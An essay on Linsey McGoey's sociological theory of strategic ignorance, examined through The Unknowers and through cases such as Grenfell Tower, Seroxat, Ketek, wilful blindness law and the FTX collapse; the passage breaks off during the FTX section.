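# Linsey McGoey's theory of strategic ignorance and The Unknowers

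## What does McGoey mean by strategic ignorance?

In sociology, strategic ignorance refers to the ways people and institutions benefit from gaps in knowledge. A manager who never asks how a subordinate hit a sales target has a defence if the method turns out to be illegal. A government that never collects an embarrassing statistic does not have to explain it. On this view, not knowing is a resource that some people have far better access to than others.

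Linsey McGoey, a professor of sociology at the University of Essex, has worked on strategic ignorance since 2007. She sets out the concept most fully in *The Unknowers* (2019), a book about ignorance and power from the eighteenth century to present-day legal defences.

### From antidepressants to a general theory

The idea began with *On the will to ignorance in bureaucracy* (2007), for which McGoey interviewed psychiatrists and health analysts in Britain about the safety of SSRIs, the class of antidepressants that includes Prozac and Seroxat. She concluded that a regulatory agency can develop a "will to ignorance" that works against the agency's own aims. The phrase draws on Nietzsche. McGoey later told the magazine New Humanist that this article introduced the phrase "strategic ignorance" to sociology. In an interview with Carrigan (2018), she said that she had not coined the term but that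 the definition was her own. A philosophical essay also titled "Strategic Ignorance", which the Diversity Reading List summarises, starts instead from the philosopher Charles Mills's work on how racial domination depends on ignorance.

In October 2009 McGoey convened a workshop on the theme in Oxford. According to the workshop's report, *strategic unknowns*, one of the closing speakers, Noortje Marres, warned against treating the idea as new, because philosophers had discussed the value of ignorance since Plato and Aristotle. Sociologists had also written about it. In *Some Social Functions of Ignorance* (1949), Wilbert Moore and Melvin Tumin argued that ignorance serves useful functions in a society, for instance by protecting the position of specialists whose clients cannot judge their work. Louis Schneider's *The Role of the Category of Ignorance in Sociological Theory* (1962) made the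 related point that sociologists rely on ignorance whenever they explain an institution by effects its members do not see. These writers mostly asked what ignorance does for a social system, whereas McGoey asks which people gain from it and how they maintain it.

The workshop led to a special issue of *Economy and Society*. In its introduction, *Strategic unknowns* (2012), McGoey extended the claim from regulators to political life in general and called ignorance "perhaps the greatest resource" both for people in power and for people subject to it. The blog Conversable Economist quotes a passage from the introduction on predicting risk. According to the passage, officials who predict a threat take credit for deterring it if it never arrives and for foresight if it does. If a threat arrives that they did not predict, they ask for more money to remedy their earlier ignorance. This is a little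 too neat, since officials sometimes lose their jobs over a threat they missed, but it shows why an authority might find an uncertain future more useful than a certain one.

McGoey also helped to build a field around the idea. According to *Hierarchies of White Advantage and Reciprist Epistemology* (2024), she and Matthias Gross coined the name "ignorance studies" for a handbook they published in 2015. Grégoire Mallard and McGoey extended the argument to international politics in *Strategic ignorance and global governance* (2018), which disputes the habit of pairing knowledge with power and ignorance with powerlessness.

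### The definition

By 2019, McGoey's definition covered both defensive and offensive strategic ignorance. *Oracles, ignorance and expertise*, Arnold's review of *The Unknowers* for the journal *ephemera*, quotes both parts from page 3 of the book. Defensive strategic ignorance means "any actions which mobilize, manufacture or exploit unknowns in a wider environment" to escape liability for something already done. Offensive strategic ignorance means creating or magnifying unknowns to win support for a future political initiative.

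McGoey's essay *Power, Ignorance and the New Philanthropic Enlightenment* (2020), written in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, gives an example of each, although she does not use the two labels there. The British and American governments used an unknown to win support when they cited low infection counts as a sign that they were managing the virus well, when the counts were low because few people had been tested. Donald Trump used ignorance defensively once the American numbers climbed, saying that his government had not acted sooner because China had withheld information from the United States. McGoey answers that China had alerted the World Health Organization by the end of December 2019, and that the US public health agency began briefing Trump in January.

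### The vocabulary, at Grenfell Tower

McGoey introduces her argument with Grenfell Tower, a block of social housing in west London. A fire there in June 2017 killed 72 people, and a public inquiry found that it was avoidable, as Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* reports. The case suits her argument because it reverses the usual picture of informed experts and an ignorant public. The tenants knew about the building's problems and had complained for years but, in Arnold's summary, their voices could not compete with those of the experts officials consulted.

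*Micro-ignorance* is McGoey's term for an individual act of ignoring. The writer Kenan Malik (2023) gives a good example from Grenfell Tower, where residents complained about the refurbishment in 2016. The chair of the council's housing scrutiny committee wrote that they were in effect getting a gift of £100,000 per flat from the state, so he was not "massively sympathetic". *Macro-ignorance* develops when many such acts harden into "rigid ideological positions and policy perspectives". At Grenfell it would be the assumption that people in social housing ought to be grateful and are poor judges of their own homes. Macro-ignorance also leads to more micro-ignorance, because an official who already holds that assumption has a reason to set aside the next complaint. McGoey returned to both concepts in *Micro-Ignorance and Macro-Ignorance in the Social Sciences* (2020).

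The rest of the vocabulary comes from the book's second chapter, and the fire can illustrate it too. A *useful unknown* is a gap in knowledge that someone benefits from and so has a reason to leave open. How a refurbished wall would behave in a fire is a useful unknown for anyone who would have to pay for a safer one. An *ignorance alibi* is a defence against responsibility based on not having known. (McGoey's earlier term, "knowledge alibi", appears among the keywords of *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012).) Whether anyone involved with Grenfell has such a defence is now a legal question. In September 2026, according to The Star's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026), police asked prosecutors to consider charges including corporate manslaughter and gross negligence manslaughter. The files cover 54 people and 20 companies, and prosecutors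 have said they will decide before 14 June 2027.

*Oracular power* is the ability to shape what a society agrees is known and unknown. Arnold treats it as the book's central concept, because whoever has it can also set up the alibis and make use of the unknowns. At Grenfell, the consultants' opinions counted as expertise, while the tenants' were dismissed as grumbling, regardless of what either group knew.

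The case also shows that the word "ignorance" is ambiguous. An official who reads a complaint and sets it aside has ignored a warning, but he is not ignorant of it. Kornhauser, writing on deliberate ignorance, distinguishes three senses of "ignorance" and two of "deliberate", starting from the dictionary meaning of "to ignore", which is to disregard on purpose. Micro-ignorance is ignoring in this sense, whereas an honest alibi requires that the person really did not know. McGoey connects the two in *Hopeful Ignorance*, an essay on a book by the philosopher Renata Salecl. She describes people under an authoritarian regime who can see smoke from a concentration camp and choose not to look into it. At first they only pretend not to know. Years later they can truthfully say that they did not know, because "performed ignorance gradually becomes genuine ignorance". This is plausible for people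 who avoided learning the facts, but much less plausible for an official who has the complaint on file.

### Secrecy, agnotology and looking away

McGoey distinguishes strategic ignorance from secrecy, in which someone knows a fact and conceals it. On page 294 of The Unknowers, in a line Arnold quotes, she writes, "Secrecy hides; strategic ignorance creates". Strategic ignorance creates a plausible reason to think that no problem exists, so that nobody investigates. Her standard example is the arms company BAE Systems. She told New Humanist that Tony Blair, when prime minister, pressed the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, to halt an investigation into bribery at the firm, and an inquiry that stops early leaves no findings to hide. McGoey does not always keep to this distinction. In the same interview she lists tactics by Monsanto and ExxonMobil "to hide evidence of environmental harm" as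 strategic ignorance, although by her own definition they sound like secrecy.

Agnotology is the study of how ignorance is produced. Kourany and Carrier (2020), in *Science and the Production of Ignorance*, credit the term to the historian Robert Proctor and include global warming and the health effects of smoking among its examples. McGoey's work overlaps a lot with agnotology, and one of her chapters is titled "Elite agnotologists". The two differ mainly in emphasis. Agnotologists typically describe a company that knows its product is dangerous and spreads doubt among everyone else, while McGoey is at least as interested in people who arrange not to find out themselves. She also complains to New Humanist that the focus on tobacco, drug and food companies has drawn attention away from governments and courts.

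Psychologists and behavioural economists use "strategic ignorance" to mean a person's avoidance of facts they would find unpleasant or inconvenient. McGoey accepts that people do this, but objects that this usage leaves out institutions, which can make looking away seem legitimate and can stop other people from learning the facts too. The University of Essex's *Ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong* (2019) reports one of her examples, in which officials in Qatar recorded the deaths of migrant workers on World Cup building sites as accidents and refused a proper investigation. Their decision determined what anyone else could learn about the deaths, whatever the officials themselves felt.

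### The free market as a blind spot

*The Unknowers* has thirteen chapters, including an introduction called "The power to ignore" and a conclusion called "The great enlargement". In it, McGoey challenges the belief that ignorance is a failing of the masses. After the Brexit vote and Trump's election in 2016, many commentators blamed uninformed voters, and the philosopher Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) had already proposed ways of tying the right to vote to political knowledge. McGoey replies that well-informed voters also have blind spots, but that theirs are seen as more respectable. The book then moves between the history of economic thought and modern scandals in newspapers, energy trading and drug regulation.

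McGoey uses history to support the book's largest claim, that belief in the "free market" is itself a macro-ignorance. She argues that no such market has ever existed. She told New Humanist that Britain and the United States grew rich through government intervention and protection that mostly benefited people who were already wealthy. In the interview with Carrigan, she said that nineteenth-century Britain, the supposed high point of free trade, relied on military conquest in India and China and on indentured labour, and that the state gave corporations new protections from liability. Forgetting this history gives today's very rich a standing ignorance alibi, because they can deny that the state helped make their fortunes.

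McGoey argues that selective reading of Adam Smith helps sustain the belief. In her 2020 essay, for example, she writes that the psychologist Steven Pinker presents Smith as believing that private profit always benefits the wider society, and leaves out that Smith wanted a legal limit on interest rates to protect debtors. She makes a similar complaint about the economist Gregory Mankiw, whose *Defending the One Percent* (2013) treats the wealth of billionaires as fairly earned. Smith thought that much of the wealth of his day came from rent-seeking, or getting money through privilege or control without producing anything in return.

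McGoey is right that Smith did not oppose all regulation, but her example of interest caps supports her case a little less well than she suggests. The main reason Smith gives for a cap in *The Wealth of Nations* is that high rates would steer capital away from sober borrowers and towards "prodigals and projectors", meaning spendthrifts and reckless promoters. Protecting poor debtors is at most a secondary theme.

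It is harder to see what makes the misreading *strategic*. McGoey calls it "groupthink" and says that even the smartest academics can be taken in, both of which describe people who are sincerely mistaken. She also says that the real history of protectionism is "both widely known and oddly ignored". Granted, the belief suits the rich, but it does not follow that anybody has kept it going for that reason.

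McGoey thinks ignorance can also serve the less powerful. Her *Lorde principle*, named after the writer Audre Lorde, holds that people can gain power by exposing what a dominant group does not know. She told New Humanist that successful social movements have always worked by exposing ignorant assumptions, such as the belief that apartheid was just or that slavery was defensible. This is narrower than her 2012 claim that ignorance is a resource for the governed as well. Under the Lorde principle, the governed mostly benefit from revealing other people's ignorance, and to do that they need someone to listen. The Grenfell tenants had been pointing out the council's ignorance for years before the fire.

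### The problem of intent

Reviewing *The Unknowers* in *ephemera*, Arnold admires the case studies but is more critical of the theory. He observes that the terms from the second chapter appear only sparsely in later chapters, mostly as illustration, and suspects this is partly because McGoey reworked some passages from earlier articles. McGoey also uses her terms loosely in interviews. She told New Humanist that the term "free market" is a *micro*-ignorance, though a doctrine two centuries old looks like a textbook case of macro-ignorance. Her usage can be defended by treating each repetition of the phrase as a small act of ignoring, but readers should not have to work that out for themselves.

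Arnold also finds the word "elite" too vague. The book speaks of "the wealthy", "poorer groups" and "America's power elite", and he worries that this suggests a class of people who can freely combine history and current knowledge to suit their goals. An early catalogue entry for McGoey's *The Unknowers* even has the word in its subtitle, *How Elite Ignorance Rules the World*. McGoey has since made much the same objection to Mills's concept of "white ignorance". Her 2024 article criticises it for lumping together a 74-year-old bartender and cleaner in Florida with Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary during the invasion of Iraq, and for crediting white people with an almost superhuman capacity for calculation. In *Hopeful Ignorance*, people are more "elite" *at ignorance* if they have influence over what others learn, for example by setting a school curriculum. This usage is better because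 it ties the word to a position someone could check.

Arnold's most serious criticism is that McGoey moves between ignorance that somebody wants and ignorance that comes from following rules or from the way an organisation works, without always making clear how the two relate. In her interview with New Humanist, McGoey answers that individual acts build up into structure, and that she does not mean a "secret cabal" is in control. When Blair stopped the BAE inquiry, he strengthened the pretence that there had been no corruption, which contributed to a much wider belief that Western governments are less corrupt than those of developing countries.

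I think this disposes of the conspiracy reading.

People who have never met, each with a private reason for not asking, can together create a gap in knowledge that nobody planned. This observation is much less helpful for explaining intent. The page 3 definition describes actions taken to avoid liability or to win support, so it requires someone with a purpose. Blair's intervention, as McGoey describes it, fits that definition. The general belief about Western governments does not, since millions of people hold it with nothing to gain. If the belief counts as strategic because it grew out of strategic acts, McGoey has to show that those acts produced it, rather than habit or honest error. If it counts simply because powerful people benefit, then almost any popular mistake that suits the rich is strategic ignorance, and the word "strategic" no longer distinguishes it from other ignorance.

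The verb "exploit" in the definition partly resolves this difficulty. A billionaire who did nothing to create the free-market story can still use it to fight a tax, and that use is strategic even if the story's origin was not. McGoey could mark the difference with her own terms, using "useful unknown" for any gap in knowledge that benefits someone, however it arose, and "strategic ignorance" only where someone acted to create, keep or exploit it. Other scholars already make finer distinctions, and the *ephemera* editorial *Organised ignorance* lists strategic ignorance alongside wilful ignorance, non-knowledge and several other concepts, each for a different aspect of the subject. On the narrower usage, the BAE affair remains a case of strategic ignorance, if McGoey has the facts right. Free-market doctrine becomes a useful unknown that some people have exploited, though the book does not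 establish how many of them knew better.

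## How does not knowing protect people from blame, and can it be proved?

Ignorance can benefit the same person twice, which McGoey calls its "double value". Davies and McGoey (2012) developed this idea from the 2008 financial crisis in *Rationalities of ignorance*, and McGoey (2012) summarizes it in *Making a buck in a blind man's world*. Before the crash, silence about the risks of credit default swaps and similar products let a profitable trade continue, although some of the people in it were uneasy. After the crash, they could cite their own ignorance as an excuse for what they had done.

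Not knowing protects people from blame in four steps. A warning appears, nobody follows it up, the profitable activity continues, and when the harm comes out, those involved defend themselves by saying they didn't know. The second step matters most. Following up a warning might show that all is well, which adds little to profits, or that something is wrong, which ends them and leaves a record that somebody knew. When Queen Elizabeth asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed the financial crisis coming, McGoey thought the better question was why anyone in finance would have wanted to notice.

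This is a persuasive account of incentives, but it does not show that any particular banker suspected the truth and looked away. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz's *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011) found that bank chief executives had not sold down their own shares before the crash and lost heavily on them, which is evidence that they believed their banks were sound. But *The Wages of Failure* (2010), by Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues, calculated that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had together already taken out more than $2 billion in bonuses and share sales since 2000, so they could have been sincerely wrong and still have had little reason to check.

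### Seroxat

McGoey's original case, the safety of SSRI antidepressants in Britain, involves two gaps in knowledge. One concerned the dose for adults. In March 2004 Richard Brook, head of the mental health charity Mind, resigned from the expert group reviewing the drugs. Brook wrote that the regulator had held the crucial data on Seroxat doses since 1990, according to McGavin's *Drug safety agency is accused of cover-up* (2004). In 2003 doctors had told about 17,000 people to take more than the recommended 20mg. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), had just sent doctors a "reminder" of the right dose, and it denied any cover-up (BBC News, *Charity chief slams drug watchdog*, 2004). It had also warned Brook that he could be prosecuted for disclosing confidential trial data, according to Liberal England's *Antidepressant medication* (2004), a blog summary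 of the Guardian's report.

If Brook was right, the regulator was not ignorant at all. It had the data and did not act on it.

The other gap concerned children. Medical News Today reports that in May 2003 the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), gave the MHRA trial results on under-18s. The results showed that those on Seroxat had a higher risk of suicidal behaviour than those on a placebo, and that the drug was no better than the placebo at treating their depression. According to the campaign group Social Audit's *What's New?*, the MHRA's chairman, Alasdair Breckenridge, told the BBC programme Panorama that month that one could say "with great firmness" that these drugs did not increase the risk of suicidal thoughts. About 7,000 under-18s were taking Seroxat at the time. The legal blog Head of Legal reports that the MHRA later claimed GSK had known since 1998 that the drug did not work in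 depressed children.

GSK denied acting improperly, telling Chemistry World that it had reported the data as soon as they were available and had never intended the drug for this age group. Head of Legal points out, however, that in 2003 GSK was planning to apply for a children's licence. After investigating for four and a half years, the MHRA announced in March 2008 that it would not prosecute, because the law in force at the time had not been clear enough. *Seroxat and the suppression of clinical trial data* (McGoey and Jackson, 2009) traces this outcome to gaps in the duty of candour that everyone had assumed drug companies owed the regulator. Because the law was unclear, GSK did not need to plead ignorance of the facts to avoid prosecution.

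In her doctoral thesis, *The value of ignorance*, McGoey (2007) concludes from interviews with the MHRA's expert advisers that regulators used ignorance to escape liability for not disclosing side effects when they first learned of them. On this account, their ignorance alibi was partly false, because they knew about the effects. McGoey (2010), in *Profitable failure*, describes a real gap in knowledge. Early trials did not reveal a suicide risk because researchers had excluded suicidal patients on ethical grounds. "There's nothing underhand about that," an epidemiologist told her. The gap protected the drug, although nobody had created it for that purpose.

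The regulator's chief executive, Kent Woods, described the same incentive as McGoey. In remarks reproduced by PLG Group, he said that MHRA staff could know only what a company chose to tell them, and that companies might even have "a positive disincentive to explore the data" fully.

### Ketek

In a 2012 article on the antibiotic Ketek, which was linked to liver failure, McGoey found that doctors, regulators and manufacturers competed over "who can attest to the least knowledge" of how safe and effective drugs were. Congressional investigators later established much about who knew what.

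The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ketek* recounts that in 2001 reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worried about signs of liver damage from the drug. The manufacturer, Aventis, then ran a large safety trial called Study 3014. It hired one firm, PPD, to monitor the trial and another, Copernicus, to protect the patients. Anne Kirkman-Campbell enrolled 407 patients, more than any other doctor. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008), the transcript of a hearing, subcommittee chairman Bart Stupak listed the warning signs at her clinic, including forged signatures on consent forms, patients who joined the trial while the office was closed for lunch, and no side effects among the first 300 patients.

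Ann Marie Cisneros, who worked for PPD, inspected the clinic in February 2002 and called Copernicus to ask it to step in. According to Stupak, Copernicus did nothing. In July, Aventis sent the FDA the study's results, including the clinic's data. The FDA discovered the fraud through a routine audit, and Kirkman-Campbell went to prison.

In January 2003 the FDA withheld what it knew about the problems with Study 3014 from its own advisory panel, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley letter to FDA commissioner* (2007). The agency said it did not want to compromise a continuing investigation, The Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence* reports. On 25 March 2004 its scientific investigators wrote in a memo that the study involved "multiple instances of fraud", according to *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, published by Senator Grassley's office.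 The FDA approved Ketek a week later. Its commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, later told Congress that the agency had disregarded the study. David Ross, the drug's main reviewer, replied that without it the evidence of safety "was just not there", as FDAnews' *Von Eschenbach defends agency decisions before House subcommittee* reports.

In June 2007 an FDA agent recommended prosecuting Aventis. The federal prosecutor declined, reasoning that a fraud conviction was unlikely because the FDA had not relied on the study and had approved the drug while the investigation was open. The FDA's defence of its own conduct therefore also helped protect Aventis from prosecution.

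No court has tested Stupak's accusation against Aventis. If it is accurate, every organisation in the chain had been warned by the time the FDA approved the drug, and each could still claim only that it lacked proof. In *Inert facts and the illusion of knowledge*, a study of HIV clinics, Heimer (2012) calls this "distributed ignorance", in which people use the division of labour as a pretext for keeping awkward facts apart.

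### The News of the World

In 2003 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in Britain, raided the home of private investigator Steve Whittamore and seized notebooks recording thousands of requests from journalists for personal information. Its report *What Price Privacy Now?* (2006) attributed 228 of the transactions to 23 journalists at the News of the World, but the office prosecuted none of the journalists. Alexander Owens, a former investigator at the office, told the Leveson Inquiry into the press in 2011 that a deputy commissioner, Francis Aldhouse, had called the newspapers "too big for us", which Aldhouse denied.

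The notebooks gave the regulator a reason to question the paper's journalists, but they did not prove that the paper was hacking phones, because they were mostly about illegally obtained records rather than hacked voicemail. When the hacking scandal broke in 2011, Rupert Murdoch, whose company owned the paper, said he knew nothing about it. McGoey uses this denial to introduce her theory. When an MP asked about wilful blindness, Murdoch replied that "we were not ever guilty of that". A majority of the Commons culture committee concluded in 2012 that if he had taken no steps to inform himself, he had turned a blind eye.

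Nothing suggests that the regulator held back to help Murdoch, so any gap it left was at most a useful unknown for him, not his own strategy.

### When does it pay not to know?

The following example, which is not McGoey's, shows how the incentive works. A product will earn a firm £50 million, but there is a 20% chance that it has a dangerous defect. If the product is defective, the firm will owe £40 million if it did not know about the defect and £300 million if it did. A free test would show whether the product is defective.

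| What the firm does | Calculation (£ million) | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Sells untested, and courts accept its ignorance | 50 − 0.2 × 40 | £42 million |
| Tests, and withdraws the product if it is defective | 0.8 × 50 | £40 million |
| Sells untested, and courts treat avoidance as knowledge | 50 − 0.2 × 300 | −£10 million |

The firm does better by refusing a free test. In general, if *P* is the profit, *p* the chance of a defect and *L* the liability without knowledge, selling untested yields *P* − *pL* and testing yields (1 − *p*)*P*. Not testing is therefore more profitable whenever *L* is less than *P*, as long as the penalty for knowingly selling a defective product is high enough that the firm would withdraw it. The chance of a defect affects how much the firm gains by not testing, but not whether it gains.

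Courts would not have to treat avoidance as knowledge very often to make testing the better choice. With these numbers, they would have to do so in more than one defective case in 26, or more than one in six if an ignorant firm owed nothing. Lawmakers could also raise the liability for ignorant firms above £50 million, and then nobody would need to prove what the firm knew. The incentive not to test is probably stronger for an individual manager, who collects a bonus now and may have left by the time anyone sues.

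### Wilful blindness

The law addresses cases like the firm in the example through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberately avoiding a fact as equivalent to knowing it. American lawyers call a judge's direction to the jury about it the "ostrich instruction". The doctrine goes back to an English case of 1861, *Regina v. Sleep*. The nickname is American and much later, although the publisher's description of *The Unknowers* dates it to the 1860s.

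The US Supreme Court set out the modern test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A subsidiary of Global-Tech had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, then asked a lawyer to check its design against existing patents without mentioning the copying. The court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant both to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. It rejected a looser test that required only deliberate indifference to a known risk.

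The firm in the example would probably escape liability, because a 20% chance is not a high probability and failing to run a test may not count as a deliberate action. The doctrine applies to people who are nearly certain of something and take steps to avoid confirming it, which leaves out much of what McGoey calls strategic ignorance.

McGoey's main example of the wilful blindness doctrine succeeding is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The judge told the jury to consider wilful blindness, according to RCW Literary Agency's *Wilful Blindness*, and in May 2006 the jury convicted the former chief executives, Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling. McGoey told New Humanist that their direct role in the wrongdoing was unclear but that they "should and could have known". This misdescribes the law a little, because failing to know what one should have known is negligence, which is not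 enough for wilful blindness. It also understates the prosecution's case, which was mainly that the two men did know. Former colleagues testified that they did.

Lay died in July 2006 before he could appeal, so a judge vacated his conviction. In 2010 the Supreme Court rejected one of the legal theories behind Skilling's conspiracy conviction, but an appeals court upheld all his convictions in 2011. In 2013 a judge cut his sentence from 24 years to 14. None of these decisions depended on the ostrich instruction. McGoey calls Enron "a fairly isolated case" in a poor American record of prosecuting white-collar crime. It is even more isolated than she suggests, because only Skilling's convictions still stand.

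She also argues that American courts increasingly accept ignorance of the law as an excuse in complex financial and tax cases. In tax cases, at least, this excuse is decades old and not limited to the rich. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a sincere misunderstanding of tax law, however unreasonable, can defeat a charge of wilful evasion. The defendant was an airline pilot, and a second jury still convicted him.

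### Can anyone prove it?

McGoey concedes that nobody knows how often strategic ignorance works, because the most successful examples are "the tactics that work so well that they can never be detected". This is a problem for the theory, because if both a scandal and the absence of one confirm it, nothing could count against it.

I think the theory can be tested, though. An undetected case can't be, but the theory also predicts where people will look and where they won't, and those predictions can turn out wrong. If the consequences of knowing get worse while the consequences of not knowing stay minor, people should look less. American patent law is a good place to check, because courts there can triple the damages when a company infringes a patent knowingly. In *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game*, Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri (2003) describe lawyers who respond by telling engineers not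 to read patents. Here lawyers explicitly recommend the strategy, so nobody has to infer it from silence.

Good evidence of strategic ignorance in a single case would show that a warning reached a particular person who could have checked it easily, had a reason to prefer no answer, did not check, and later relied on not having known. Evidence of how the same organisation treated equally serious warnings when no money was at stake would help even more, because an organisation that neglects every warning is just badly run. By this standard, Ketek is a fairly strong case, although the parties may have known too much for "ignorance" to be the right word. The Information Commissioner's Office had the warning and the means to check, but its motive is in dispute. The argument about 2008 is the weakest because it describes the incentives of a whole industry.

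Researchers can sometimes collect this kind of evidence. In *Juggling Ambiguity in Sustained Ignoring Work*, Essén and Alvesson (2026) studied the Karolinska Institute and its hospital in Stockholm, where managers dismissed warnings about the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini for five years before the institute fired him in 2016. They read 5,793 pages of documents and then interviewed people involved. The documents established that the warnings had arrived, but not how managers had justified ignoring them. Essén and Alvesson conclude that managers treated questions of ability and responsibility as clear, and the truth of the accusations as hopelessly unclear. The managers also looked for some information, so they don't fit a simple picture of people who refuse to know. The interviews took place years after the scandal, when everyone had a reputation to protect. Essén and Alvesson also chose the case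 because it was extreme, so it shows that ignoring can be traced but not how common it is.

Researchers can watch people decide not to know in a laboratory. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) asked participants to choose between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger. Option A gave the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, while option B gave each $5. When participants could see all the payoffs, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, they could still see their own payoffs, but a coin toss had determined whether the stranger's payoffs were the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% did not. Among those whose payoffs were the same as in the first version, only 38% chose the equal split.

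This experiment was small, with only 16 people behind the last figure, but later research supports the effect. *Ignorance by Choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues covering 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided easily available information, and that altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points compared with when people received the information automatically.

These experiments mostly test whether people excuse themselves. McGoey's theory also depends on *other* people accepting the excuse, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?* (2014), Björn Bartling and colleagues let a third party punish the chooser. People who had stayed ignorant received less punishment for an unfair result than people who had knowingly caused it. The experiments make the individual step in McGoey's mechanism believable, but they study students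 deciding whether to click a button. They do not show that any institution, such as a drug company with lawyers, has been organised around that mechanism.

### Ignorance without a strategist

Much of the ignorance that looks strategic may have more ordinary causes. Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, put less weight on plans made at the top. They separate how much people want not to know from how hard it is to find out, and argue that both can change over time. People ignore problems because their profession discourages awkward questions, because colleagues do the same, because they want to think well of themselves, or because the information is hard to get. Before 2008, a junior trader selling mortgage securities might have struggled to understand them, while a senior partner at the same firm could have found out about them fairly easily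 but had more reason not to.

Alvesson and colleagues' main example is Google. Tristan Harris, a design ethicist there, sent 15 or 20 colleagues a presentation arguing that the company had a moral responsibility for how its products captured people's attention. By his account, about 400 people were viewing it at once by the next day, and the chief executive, Larry Page, heard about it in three separate meetings, but nothing happened afterwards. Alvesson and colleagues suggest that employees took management's silence as a sign that the subject was unwelcome and dropped it. They admit that this is somewhat speculative, and they set aside the company's profit motive, which McGoey would surely have started with.

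Their account explicitly excludes fraud, deception and cases where someone has a clear motive to use ignorance as a shield. McGoey cares most about these cases, so the account does not refute hers. It is more useful for the many cases in between. Paul and Haddad (2019), in *Beyond evidence versus truthiness*, describe one such case in Austria, where the authorities either did not collect individual vaccination records or did not share them between regions. Officials said a central register would cost too much. Paul and Haddad found no deliberate plan to stay ignorant, but they noticed that the gap in records also made it hard to judge how well the vaccination programme was working.

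## Does strategic ignorance explain why so many missed the FTX fraud?

FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies. Sam Bankman-Fried started it in 2019, two years after co-founding the trading firm Alameda Research. In November 2022, a leaked Alameda balance sheet set off a rush of withdrawals, which FTX could not pay because Bankman-Fried had moved customers' deposits to Alameda. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to Neumeister's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026).

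A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he is serving 25 years. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). He had argued that the trial judge wrongly excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that people would eventually get their money back. The judges said he had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, even if he meant to return it (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026).

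He was also a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. In less than nine months of 2022, his FTX Future Fund gave the movement's causes more than $160 million, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. About $33 million of this went to organisations connected to William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism.

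### McGoey on rich donors

McGoey described a general version of the problem in a 2020 essay on philanthropy, two years before FTX collapsed. She argues that people overrate donors' knowledge and moral intentions because the donors are rich. Grantees are in the best position to correct a donor's mistakes, but donors often prefer lecturing them to listening. Reporters have their own reasons to go along with donors' inflated reputations. A journalist at Fast Company told McGoey that the magazine ran so many stories about the Gates Foundation because clicks soared whenever Gates was in the headline.

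Her historical example is Henry Ford, whose newspaper published antisemitic propaganda between the wars. Ford later apologised but blamed his editors, and much of the public sympathised, although his staff insisted that he had made the decisions. Ford had what *The Unknowers* calls an ignorance alibi, and his reputation helped people believe it.

The essay does not claim that grantees have reasons to keep quiet, but that is an obvious next step, and Bankman-Fried's case supplies some evidence for it. An early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged people from criticising him, especially those who hoped to work in it later. In September 2022, before the collapse, a writer using the name Sven Rone made a similar argument, warning that depending on very rich donors could conflict with the movement's commitment to critical thought (quoted in Carmichael,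 2023, *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*).

McGoey wrote about effective altruism directly in a January 2023 essay for Jacobin, *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century*. It opens with a racist email that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom sent in 1996. The summary at the top, which an editor may have written, attributes the movement to "elite arrogance and naivete" and the support of billionaires like Bankman-Fried. That gets the order of events partly backwards, because the movement helped Bankman-Fried become a billionaire before he funded it. He was an undergraduate with no fortune when MacAskill recruited him. Alameda's first funding then came from two of the movement's donors, Luke Ding, who invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, who lent it $110 million in cryptocurrency.

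Arrogance and naivety are also different from strategic ignorance, which requires a purpose. Researcher Carla Cremer's Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk*, is closer to McGoey's theory, although it does not depend on her concept. According to a reader's comment under Griffes (2023), a forum post linking to the essay, Cremer does not see utilitarianism as the main cause of what Bankman-Fried did, and she proposes reforms to the movement.

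### What the warnings were about

In April 2018, four Alameda executives asked Bankman-Fried to resign. In a planning document that TIME reviewed, they accused him of "misreporting numbers", failing to tell investors about poor performance and lying for his own gain. He refused, so they left, along with about half of the 30 employees.

Around the same time, co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill and two other leaders of the movement, Nick Beckstead (who later ran the Future Fund) and Holden Karnofsky (of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy). Mac Aulay's concerns included Bankman-Fried's honesty, his relationships with subordinates and his taking full ownership of the company after promising otherwise. In emails that TIME saw, one senior figure wrote that MacAskill had dismissed such worries as "rumor".

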